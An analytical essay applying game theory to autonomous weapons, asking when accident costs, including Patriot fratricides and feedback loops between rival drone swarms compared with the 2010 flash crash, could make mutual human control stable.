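# Accident costs between opposing autonomous weapons, and when they make mutual human control stable

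## The two choices facing rival militaries, and the idea of a shared accident cost

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Two rival militaries that can both build such weapons face a problem familiar from earlier arms races. If only one side has them, it can expect an advantage and its rival can expect to suffer. If both have them, the advantage largely cancels out, but both sides still have to pay for the weapons. Autonomous weapons can also have accidents. One may fire on the wrong target, including its own side's troops. The weapons of two opposing forces may also set each other off, and a clash that no government ordered may widen into a fight that neither side wanted.

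Some writers on military technology see these accidents as a reason for restraint. If the accidents are costly enough, each side might prefer to keep a person in charge of every attack, provided the other does too. This depends partly on the size of the expected cost, but even more on who bears it and whether it arises as soon as one side deploys the weapons or only once both have.

### Autonomy and the human role

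Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, use the definition in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which says an autonomous weapon system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". ("Engage" means attack.) A cruise missile that steers itself for an hour towards coordinates an officer entered before launch is not autonomous in this sense, because the officer selected the target.

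A person can have several different roles in operating a weapon that performs some tasks on its own. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Scharre (2016) classifies these roles by what the person can still do once the weapon is running.

The person may approve each attack, with the machine stopping until they do. Military writers call this having a human "in the loop". Many of the attack drones now flying over Ukraine work this way. An operator picks the target, and image-recognition software then locks on to it for the final stage of the attack. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, this was until recently the only way either army used machine vision at scale.

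A person may instead supervise with a veto, so that the machine attacks unless someone stops it. The human is then "on the loop". The US Navy's Phalanx gun, a radar-guided cannon that protects warships from incoming missiles, can work this way while the crew watches. Altmann and Sauer explain that militaries accept this arrangement because a missile or mortar shell may leave too little time for a human to react. They prefer to call such defences "automatic", since the systems repeat a fixed routine against inanimate targets in a fairly orderly setting, but they admit that the line between automatic and autonomous is unclear. Under the definition used here, a gun that fires without anyone's approval is autonomous even if someone can veto the attack.

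Finally, the person may be absent, or "out of the loop". On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, which resembles a small model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that operators sent the drone towards the station, and that software trained to recognise propane tanks took over choosing the target on the approach. The drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up short of the tanks. It carried a camera and a minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars but no antenna, so nobody could have called it off. It meets the definition because software chose the target within the station, even though a person had chosen the station. The evidence comes from Ukrainian investigators, who examined the wreckage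 and the code. New York Times reporters photographed the computers from two similar drones.

The evidence for an earlier case is thinner. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an appeal for a treaty, writes that a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, about two years before. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) traces that account to a Ukrainian arms manufacturer.

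Autonomous attacks do happen in Ukraine, but they were still the exception in the autumn of 2026. Both armies were testing drones that choose their own targets, though *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) judged that a battlefield dominated by such drones had "not yet arrived". *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that Russian forces struck Kyiv on 2 December with drones that used autonomous guidance. Some Russian designs can also find and select targets without an operator, but it is unclear whether the drones over Kyiv did so.

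Here, "human control" means a policy of having a person approve each attack. The alternative, "deploying", means using autonomous weapons, whether supervised or unsupervised.

### Four outcomes and three games

Suppose that two rivals must each choose between keeping human control and deploying autonomous weapons, without knowing what the other will do. Real militaries choose by degrees and revise their choices, but the difficulty already arises in this simpler version. A side's payoff is R if both keep human control, T if it alone deploys, S if only the rival deploys, and P if both deploy. These payoffs exclude the cost of accidents. In this example, R = 0, T = 3, P = −1 and S = −4. Each cell in the table gives this side's payoff first and the rival's second.

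| | Rival keeps human control | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **This side keeps human control** | 0, 0 | −4, 3 |
| **This side deploys** | 3, −4 | −1, −1 |

The numbers are illustrative and their unit is arbitrary, but there are reasons for their order. A drone that needs no radio link is hard to jam, and it reacts without waiting for a signal to travel to an operator and back. Altmann and Sauer consider the time saved a clear advantage over a slower, remotely controlled opponent, so T is positive and S is negative. S is slightly further from zero than T, on the assumption that general staffs fear falling behind somewhat more than they value getting ahead. When both sides deploy, each has paid for an arsenal that gives it no edge and faces a faster enemy than before, so P is slightly below zero.

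With these payoffs the two sides are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, which is defined by the ranking T > R > P > S. If the rival keeps human control, a side that deploys gets 3 instead of 0. This difference, T − R, is called the temptation, or g. If the rival deploys, a side that also deploys gets −1 instead of −4. This difference, P − S, is called the matching gain, or m. Both happen to equal 3 here, and because both are positive, each side does better by deploying whatever the other does. The two therefore end at −1 each when they could have had 0 each. Mutual deployment is the only stable outcome, or *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone.

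The prisoner's dilemma is named after a story about two arrested men who each do better by confessing, whatever the other does, to the district attorney's benefit. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare apply the game to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union kept building weapons because neither could be sure the other wasn't doing the same. Both became less secure and less wealthy as a result. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes the same order of preferences within a single country, where every citizen wants national defence but would like others to pay for it. The state solves this problem by imposing taxes. Two rival states have no such authority above them, so any solution has to come from the payoffs.

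In a *stag hunt* the payoffs do offer one. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone, and a hunter whose partner has left goes hungry. The ranking is R > T > P > S, with R and T having changed places. Lower T in the table from 3 to −0.5, leave the rest as it was, and the result is a stag hunt: a side whose rival is restrained now gets 0 from restraint and −0.5 from deploying. Mutual human control has become stable. Mutual deployment is stable too, however, since a side whose rival deploys still prefers −1 to −4. (T could even drop below P without disturbing either result. All that matters for stability is that R exceeds T and that P exceeds S.)

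Which of the two outcomes the rivals reach then depends on what each believes about the other, and restraint can require high confidence. If the rival keeps human control with probability p, restraint yields −4(1 − p) on average and deploying yields −0.5p − (1 − p), so restraint is better only if p is above 6/7, or about 86 per cent. Such confidence would be hard to gain. Russia and Ukraine both maintain that a human commander chooses among the options that their battle-management software presents. In Dominican Republic Post's *'Attacks will be fully autonomous'* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, Marina Miron, who researches military AI at King's College London, said it is "impossible to find out" how far that is true.

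In March 2016, Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described preferences much like those in a stag hunt. In remarks that Altmann and Sauer quote, he said the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except for tasks that require faster-than-human reactions, such as cyber warfare. But he said it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how best to compete. Taken at face value, this means the United States would match its rival's choice, whether restraint or deployment. The remarks are weak evidence about the real payoffs, though, because a government in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to say the same thing, since doing so would require no sacrifice and might keep the rival restrained a little longer.

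*Chicken* takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. The worst outcome for both is that neither does. The ranking is T > R > S > P, which the table gives if P is lowered from −1 to −5 and T stays at 3. Deploying is still better than restraint against a restrained rival, 3 against 0, but restraint is now better against a rival that has deployed, −4 against −5. The stable outcomes are therefore the two in which one side deploys and the other does not. (The game also has an equilibrium in which each side chooses at random with certain odds.) Mutual human control is no more stable than it was in the prisoner's dilemma, since each side would abandon it if it expected the other to keep it.

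### The accident argument

Expected losses from accidents are subtracted from these payoffs. A side that deploys autonomous weapons must expect some of these losses, because the weapons will sometimes hit the wrong thing. The expected loss is the probability of each kind of accident multiplied by the damage it does, summed over all kinds. Only losses beyond those expected under full human control should count, because soldiers also shoot at the wrong people. The idea under examination is that accidents between rival machines hurt both sides, and that if they do enough damage, both sides will prefer human control.

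The hope is that accident costs turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Bruns (2018), writing about the management of shared resources, notes that changes in the ranking of outcomes can do this. Whether accident costs do so depends on which payoff they change. The stag hunt above came from lowering T, the payoff to a side that deploys alone. But two fleets of autonomous weapons can collide only when both sides have deployed, so the cost of a collision lowers P, the payoff when both deploy. Lowering P by itself does not reduce the temptation to deploy alone, and a large enough reduction leads to chicken.

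The MIT notes rank the payoffs from 4 for the best outcome to 1 for the worst, which is enough to tell the three games apart. When an accident cost is subtracted, the distances between the payoffs determine whether the ranking changes. A claim that accidents will restrain both sides is therefore incomplete without some statement of how large that cost must be.

Two works did much to shape the idea, though neither is game theory. In a report, Scharre compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that wait for human approval, and warns of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces. He advises militaries to weigh such risks against military utility and the disadvantages of keeping a human in the loop. This advice concerns one military's own arsenal and does not treat the rival's choice as a separate variable. Altmann and Sauer extend the concern to relations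 between states. They write that the danger of fratricide happening too fast for humans to intervene gives militaries an incentive to avoid full autonomy and keep people as a fail-safe. They also argue that interactions between opposing systems threaten strategic stability as a whole.

People usually state the argument in terms of an incentive, without a threshold for how large it must be. An incentive of unknown size may be too small. Altmann and Sauer evidently think this one is, at least on its own, since they argue in the same article that autonomous weapons are bound to lead to an arms race.

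## Accidents caused by one side's autonomous weapons

A state that deploys autonomous weapons will have accidents even if its rival never deploys any. For example, a weapon can mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile when no opposing autonomous weapon is nearby. Military planners who hope to be the only side deploying these weapons therefore have to weigh such accidents against the advantage they expect, with little evidence except engineering arguments and a handful of investigated cases.

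### How a failure becomes a loss

Scharre divides the risk into the probability that a system fails and the damage it would then do. He counts as a failure any behaviour the operator did not intend, even if nothing breaks. With an autonomous weapon, the main concern is an *unintended engagement*, an attack on a target its operators did not mean to attack. This is fratricide if the target belongs to the weapon's own side or an ally.

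The damage depends on what Scharre calls "damage potential", the harm a failing system could do before a person can correct it. This reflects how hazardous the task is (how heavily armed the weapon is, what it targets and who is nearby) and how long the failure lasts before a person intervenes. Roughly, damage potential is the harm done per minute multiplied by the number of minutes before someone intervenes, up to the limit of the weapon's ammunition. A person who approves each attack may approve a bad one, but can see the result before approving the next. A supervisor with a veto has to notice the fault, work out what is wrong and send a command, and by then a fast weapon may have done all the damage it can.

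To show how much the human role matters, Scharre compares four weapons that attack enemy radars. Suppose all four have the same sensor and software, and the software starts mistaking friendly radars for enemy ones.

| Weapon | Who chooses the target | Time to search | Wrong attacks before a person can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person, before launch | About 4½ minutes | One |
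| Harpy, a drone that crashes into radars | Software | Over 2½ hours | One for each Harpy already in the air |
| Reusable drone with human approval (hypothetical) | A person approves each strike | Hours, but it cannot fire unapproved | One |
| Reusable autonomous drone (hypothetical) | Software | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

A weapon that fails less often can still have a higher expected loss. If the drone with human approval malfunctions once in 1,000 missions and hits one wrong target each time, it averages one wrong attack per 1,000 missions. If the autonomous drone malfunctions half as often but fires all six of its missiles each time, it averages three. The reusable autonomous drone also poses a danger that the Harpy does not. Launching a Harpy is already a decision to use force, but a commander could send a reusable drone on patrol during a crisis, before any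 fighting. The drone might then correctly identify an enemy radar and attack it before anyone had decided to use force.

Copies of the same software share the same faults. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers as they crossed the international date line, because nobody had tested the software for the crossing. Scharre points out that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way.

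For the same average number of failures, a fault shared by many weapons raises the expected cost only if simultaneous failures do more harm than separate ones. If 100 drones each have a one-in-2,000 chance of failing on any given day, the average is 0.05 failures a day, whether they fail independently, nearly always one at a time, or all together, about once in 2,000 days. In war, simultaneous failures may well do more harm, since an army can replace one lost air-defence battery but might not survive losing its air defences along a whole front in an afternoon. Separate failures also give warning, so a commander can ground the other 99 drones after the first one fails.

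### Why testing misses failures

Some faults are ordinary programming errors. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, so even at those lower rates it would have 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most would be harmless.

The harder failures happen when parts that work as designed, or nearly so, interact badly. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". In Scharre's account of the theory, a system is prone to them when it is *complex*, so its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not foresee, and *tightly coupled*, so trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can react.

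Perrow's standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed in their pipes, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

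Testing each part would not have revealed that sequence, and testing every combination of conditions is impossible. A system with only 30 on-off conditions has more than a billion possible states. Militaries therefore discover some failures only in use.

The theory implies that a complex, tightly coupled system will eventually fail, but it gives no failure rate, which limits its use in estimating accident costs. Scharre acknowledges that nuclear power and air travel have become much safer. Even if an accident is inevitable, military planners would worry little about it if it happened only once in a thousand years.

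Unlike power stations, however, weapons have an enemy who wants them to fail. The enemy might break into the software or feed false data to the sensors (*spoofing*). It might also learn how the weapon reacts and lure it into reacting badly, which Scharre calls "behavioral hacking". Soldiers who heard a radio order to attack their own side would probably take it for a ruse, but software may have no such check. Making the weapon more predictable for its operators does not solve the problem, because a perfectly predictable weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) argues.

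An accident rate measured in peacetime exercises is likely to be lower than the rate in war, because an enemy can deliberately trigger failures. It can wait until a failure would do the most harm, and it can exploit a fault that every copy of the weapon shares. It doesn't need autonomous weapons to do this, so a rival that keeps human control can still raise the deployer's accident costs.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

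The best-documented accidents of this kind involved the Patriot, an American air defence system, during the US-led invasion of Iraq. The Patriot's computer classifies whatever its radar tracks. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2017) describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. He is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory and led the Army's study of human factors in the accidents.

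Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) attributes this partly to the classification criteria, which covered the many such missiles available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's descent met these criteria. Its transponder should have identified it as friendly but did not respond to the battery's query, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted query, and its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

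The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed the pilot and navigator. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The British inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts it at less than ten seconds.

Commanders then told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone had taken a second look. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor killed the pilot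 of a US Navy F/A-18 that, in Hawley's reconstruction, its own seeker had found in the area.

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were these aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, estimated that with some 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot units, the system had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could produce a few deaths. Both figures are right, but the second shows how an error rate that looks negligible in tests can lead to deaths when many friendly aircraft are flying.

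The Board also found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that crews had learned to trust the software. After 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, officers had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of other aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). Patriot tests in the early 1990s had already shown "very high 'fratricide' levels", according to a 1996 Pentagon report cited by CBS News.

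Only the F/A-18 case clearly involved an autonomous weapon as defined here. A person authorised the shot at the Tornado, so that loss formally counts as an accident under human control. But the crew had little to go on except the computer's classification, and they had been trained to trust it. In Hawley's view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. If so, a policy of human approval may prevent fewer accidents than its wording suggests, and the difference between the two policies shrinks.

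Human involvement limited the damage. Scharre thinks the circumstances of the F/A-18 case were unlikely to recur, but that the Patriots might well have encountered another misclassified aircraft with a dead transponder. He argues that they could have shot down many more aircraft if nobody had been able to halt them. The US Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriots, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the war, and it did no harm only because Iraq happened to launch no more ballistic missiles. The loss of a weapon's use after an accident is part of the accident's cost, and could exceed the value of the aircraft shot down.

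The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and trained crews on incidents like those of 2003. But Hawley's team still saw "all-too-frequent" fratricides of a similar kind in a test of new software intended partly to prevent them. Ten years later, Hawley reported that they still occurred when a test departed from its script.

### Accidents since 2024

In more recent accidents, it is often hard to tell how much software contributed. The clearest case is the drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, because it had no link to an operator. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, writes that the dead had been sheltering close to the wall the drone hit. But its software had apparently picked out the propane tanks it was trained to find, and the drone failed on the flight towards them, so a remotely piloted drone might have hit the same wall.

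The case of an Israeli drone type that killed two of Israel's own soldiers is less clear. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF drone involved in recent fatal accident has history of failures* cites a report by the broadcaster N12 that such drones had failed to detonate at least seven times before, and that in three incidents in 2025 they had exploded while soldiers examined them. This suggests a fault in the explosives. Such accidents are a real harm of using the drone, but they would count against autonomy only if an otherwise similar weapon that required human approval were safer.

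Defenders can also make the reverse of the Patriot error and mistake a hostile aircraft for a friendly one. In January 2024 a hostile drone killed American troops at Tower 22, a US base in Jordan. Preliminary reports suggested that the defenders may have mistaken it for a returning American drone (Baldor and Madhani, 2024, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly*). It is unclear whether automation played any part, but the case illustrates a trade-off that every designer of an automatic defence faces, because stricter criteria for opening fire spare more friendly aircraft but let more hostile ones through. A state can reduce fratricide this way, but it gives up some of the military advantage that made deployment attractive.

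### The comparison with human error

People shoot at the wrong targets too. The War Zone's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* lists the Tornado with other friendly fire shootdowns. The crew of the US cruiser Vincennes had accurate instruments when it shot down the airliner Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988. The attack killed 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

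The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes tracked aircraft automatically, but the captain decided whether to fire. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) found that Aegis had collected accurate data and that the airliner was climbing. But the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. Medical specialists blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have already settled on an explanation overlook data that contradict it. The officer advising the captain did not check the altitude on the console in front of him.

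The crew had concluded that the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that an operator had picked up a military signal from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas airport and attributed it to the airliner, which was taking off. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable but missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airports were in different time zones and the flight was late. The captain was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had less than a minute to decide whether to fire.

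In this case Aegis measured the altitude correctly but the crew got it wrong, which is good evidence that automation could prevent some killings. However, software that followed the same rules might also have fired on the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. He doubted that the false altitude report had been decisive, since an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield was approaching the ship and ignoring its warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the report might have been pivotal. An autonomous system might even have fired sooner, because the captain had turned down a request to engage at 20 miles when the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter.

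People also stop attacks that software might have completed. Scharre recounts how an American airman over Serbia in April 1999 was steering a missile towards a supposed radar when the picture sharpened and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, he diverted the missile into a field.

The excess over human error could thus be positive or negative. Suppose a campaign involves 1,000 attacks, of which people would get five wrong. Autonomous weapons would normally get three wrong, but there is some chance that a shared fault would cause another 100 wrong attacks. If that chance is 1 per cent, the expected total is four, and the weapons are safer than people. If it is 5 per cent, the expected total is eight, and they are more dangerous. The break-even point is 2 per cent. It would take dozens of campaigns to tell 1 per cent from 5 per cent by experience, so a government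 may have to choose without knowing whether the excess is positive or negative.

### Who bears the loss

The excess loss to a state that deploys alone is *c_T*, and the excess loss to its restrained rival is *c_S*. The three airmen who died in the Patriot shootdowns belonged to the coalition that operated the Patriots, so their deaths count toward *c_T* to the extent that automation caused them. The withdrawal of Patriot's authority to fire also counts toward *c_T*. The deaths of the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia count toward *c_S* if a drone requiring human approval would not have killed them.

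An accident that harms one side can also harm the other. A government may care about the foreign civilians its weapons kill, or fear its allies' reaction, and c_T includes that part of the harm. The rival's commanders may also mistake a machine's error for a deliberate attack, a danger Leys raises, and the response could then harm both sides. But in wartime, a weapon that fires on its own army helps the enemy, so c_S can be negative even when c_T is large.

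Only c_T offsets the temptation to deploy alone. A weapon whose errors mostly kill the other side's civilians may do its owner very little harm. Those deaths also give the rival little reason to deploy in return, because it would suffer the same losses either way, unless its own autonomous weapons could shoot down the faulty ones.

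## How opposing autonomous systems can set each other off

When both sides deploy, each has the accidents its own weapons would have caused anyway, and each also suffers from its rival's. If nothing else went wrong, *c_P*, the expected accident loss when both deploy, would be roughly *c_T* plus *c_S*. But two fleets that meet may also do damage that neither would have done alone. This *interaction loss* equals c_P − (c_T + c_S). Suppose a side expects accidents to cost it 0.5 if it alone deploys, 0.1 if only its rival does, and 2 if both do, in the same units as the payoffs. The interaction loss is then 1.4. (It could be negative if each side's weapons were good at shooting down the other's faulty ones.)

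Altmann and Sauer describe how such a loss could arise. In a severe political crisis, two swarms of armed drones patrol close to each other. Each side's software has to react to signs of an attack within a split second, by evading or by firing back before its drones are destroyed. A glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, an unexpected turn by the other swarm, or a malfunction could start a fight.

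They add that this kind of escalation would not happen against an adversary without autonomous weapons. That holds for the fastest version. A human crew and a drone can also overreact to each other, but each exchange then has to wait for a person, who may stop to think. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both received false warnings of nuclear attack. Sunlight reflected off clouds caused one, and someone feeding training tapes into a warning system caused another. Each time, people were able to check again and find the mistake because ballistic missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers take hours.

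### Why neither side can test the combination

An air force can test its own drones against one another, but it needs a rival's software to learn how they would behave against the rival's drones. Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state would let outsiders inspect its software. They conclude that militaries could not test these interactions beforehand or predict all the possible results.

Spying would help somewhat. Altmann and Sauer think weapon software is unusually easy to steal, so a military might test its drones against a stolen copy of a rival's software. But the military would have only one version, and the rival can change its software within minutes. If each side uses ten versions during a war, there are 100 possible pairings of versions.

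A military could also test its software against a wide range of imagined opponents and reject any version that reacts badly to many of them. No air force has ever known exactly how enemy pilots would behave, and such tests would probably still prevent some clashes. But nobody can say how much of the danger they would remove, because the real opponent may behave unlike any of the imagined ones.

Altmann and Sauer describe two civilian programs that caused trouble only in combination. In April 2011 the pricing programs of two sellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. Nobody bought it at that price, and one of the sellers eventually intervened. The price had taken weeks to climb, so the sellers had plenty of time to notice.

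### A feedback loop in numbers

Suppose each side's software responds to the other's last attack by firing 1.2 times as many missiles. A programmer could reasonably choose this rule, since a slightly stronger reply might discourage further attacks. Now suppose a false alarm leads side A to fire one missile. Side B fires 1.2 in return, and A responds with 1.44 (the fractions are averages over many such clashes). Each round trip, with one reply from each side, multiplies A's fire by 1.44, so after seven round trips A is firing 1.44⁷, or about 12.8, missiles. If a round trip takes a tenth of a second, this happens in 0.7 seconds.

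The same rule looks harmless when tested against a passive opponent. A tester simulates one missile, A's drones answer with 1.2, the target does nothing, and the exchange ends. Even if a practice opponent answers at half strength, the multiplier is only 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per round trip, so the firing soon fades. B's testers would get the same results. Both sides could therefore certify their software as stable in good faith, even though the first false alarm between them would run out of control.

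If system A responds to B's last move with *a* times its strength, and B responds to A's with *b* times, each round trip multiplies the strength of the moves by *ab*. The exchange escalates if *ab* is above one and dies out if *ab* is below one.

| A's response factor | B's response factor | Product | Strength after seven round trips (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 12.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.20 | 3.6 |
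| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.23 |

B's factor of 0.8 reflects some built-in restraint, which is just enough against a rival at 1.2 but too little against a rival at 1.5. B cannot tell which rival it faces by studying its own software. Even an exchange that dies out can still involve many missiles. When the product of the two factors is 0.96, a single false alarm leads A to fire 1 + 0.96 + 0.96² + … = 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 missiles.

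Real software would not use a constant multiplier. It might ignore small provocations and answer large ones with full force, in which case most false alarms would not escalate and a few would be disastrous. The arithmetic still shows why stability depends on how the two sides' rules interact and cannot be judged from either rule alone.

The number of possible encounters also grows with the product of the two fleets' sizes. With 100 drones on each side, there are 10,000 pairs that might meet, and with 1,000 on each side there are a million. If a given pair has a one-in-a-million chance of clashing by mistake on a given day, the smaller fleets have an accidental clash about once in 100 days and the larger ones about once a day. Each side's solo accidents would increase only tenfold. The hundredfold increase in clashes is an upper limit, because drones at opposite ends of a long front never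 meet. If both sides add drones by extending the front, encounters grow roughly in line with its length. They approach a hundredfold increase only if both sides crowd the extra drones into the same airspace.

### The flash crash of 2010

The best-studied case of automated systems setting each other off comes from finance. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then recovered within about half an hour, an event known as the *flash crash*. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* contains their joint findings, and *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the central passage.

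The trouble centred on the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, in an already unsettled market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program designed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. They did not want to hold the contracts for long, and after several minutes they began selling as well, often to one another. These resales counted as volume, which let the fund's program sell faster. In a simplified version of the loop, where the program's own contracts make up all the volume, the 9 per cent rule would make its sales grow only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times within the minute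 (0.09 × 11.1 ≈ 1). Whoever chose the 9 per cent figure could not have known how often other people's programs would resell the contracts.

By 2:45:28, outstanding orders to buy E-minis had fallen to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. The fund's program had by then sold about 35,000 contracts. The broad market had fallen 5 to 6 per cent in about four and a half minutes, leaving it 9 to 10 per cent down on the day.

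At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-mini trades, paused the contract for five seconds. The safeguard is triggered when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price beyond a set range. During the pause traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new starting price. When trading resumed, the E-mini steadied and began to recover. Altmann and Sauer credit "circuit breakers" set up by the monitoring authorities with ending the crash, but in the regulators' account the halt covered only one contract on one exchange.

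Shares continued to trade, and some kept falling. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal.

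### Disputes over the cause

Researchers still disagree about what caused the crash. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to it by "spoofing", which in finance means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Aldrich and his co-authors examined every E-mini order, timed to the millisecond, and found it very unlikely that his spoofing had contributed. Sarao's sell orders were far from the market price, and imbalances between buy and sell orders at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. They found the data consistent with the regulators' explanation, a very large sale in an already unsettled market. They could not rule out that some trading programs were monitoring such distant orders and withdrew because of them.

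Aldrich and his co-authors also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 reached the market later and later as prices fell. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label those trades as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they no longer trusted the data and returned when they could see which prices were old. Aldrich and his co-authors call this explanation preliminary, and the pause may have been necessary for the correction.

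In a third paper, *The Flash Crash*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen offer another explanation. Some traders profit from price differences between markets by buying on one and selling on another, which keeps prices in line. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that this trading broke down shortly before the crash, so the fund could sell only to buyers in its own market. They call their evidence "suggestive". In INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*, Yueshen estimates that the breakdown cost the fund between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and adds that the true cause of the crash remains unclear.

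Kirilenko and his co-authors compared the day of the crash with the three days before it and found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. This is the finding most relevant to weapons, because it suggests that the programs did not malfunction and that testing any one of them against ordinary market conditions would probably have found nothing wrong. But it also limits the comparison with the feedback loop above. A large sale met a market that was running out of buyers, and the programs' usual behaviour made the fall in prices worse, but they do not seem to have responded to one another with ever stronger moves.

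Investigators of the crash had records of orders from all parties, though not the programs behind them, and still could not agree. Rival militaries would have less evidence after a clash between two swarms, because each side would hold only its own records and would have reason to distrust anything the other released.

### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Several differences make weapons more dangerous than trading programs. An exchange can halt everyone who trades on it, but no authority can do the same to two hostile states. Altmann and Sauer stress this point. *Preventing a flash war*, a Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law paper by US Army officer Kyle Brown and two co-authors, stresses it too, but proposes that states agree by treaty on a military equivalent of the trading halt. Even in finance, a halt on one exchange had limited reach. The E-mini traded on a single exchange,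 but American shares traded on a dozen, and the wildest prices appeared there after the E-mini was paused.

An exchange can also cancel a trade after the fact, which is impossible with a missile strike. Share values fell by hundreds of billions of dollars in the flash crash and recovered nearly all of it within the hour. If the losses had been permanent, that would have been one of the worst half-hours in the history of the American stock market.

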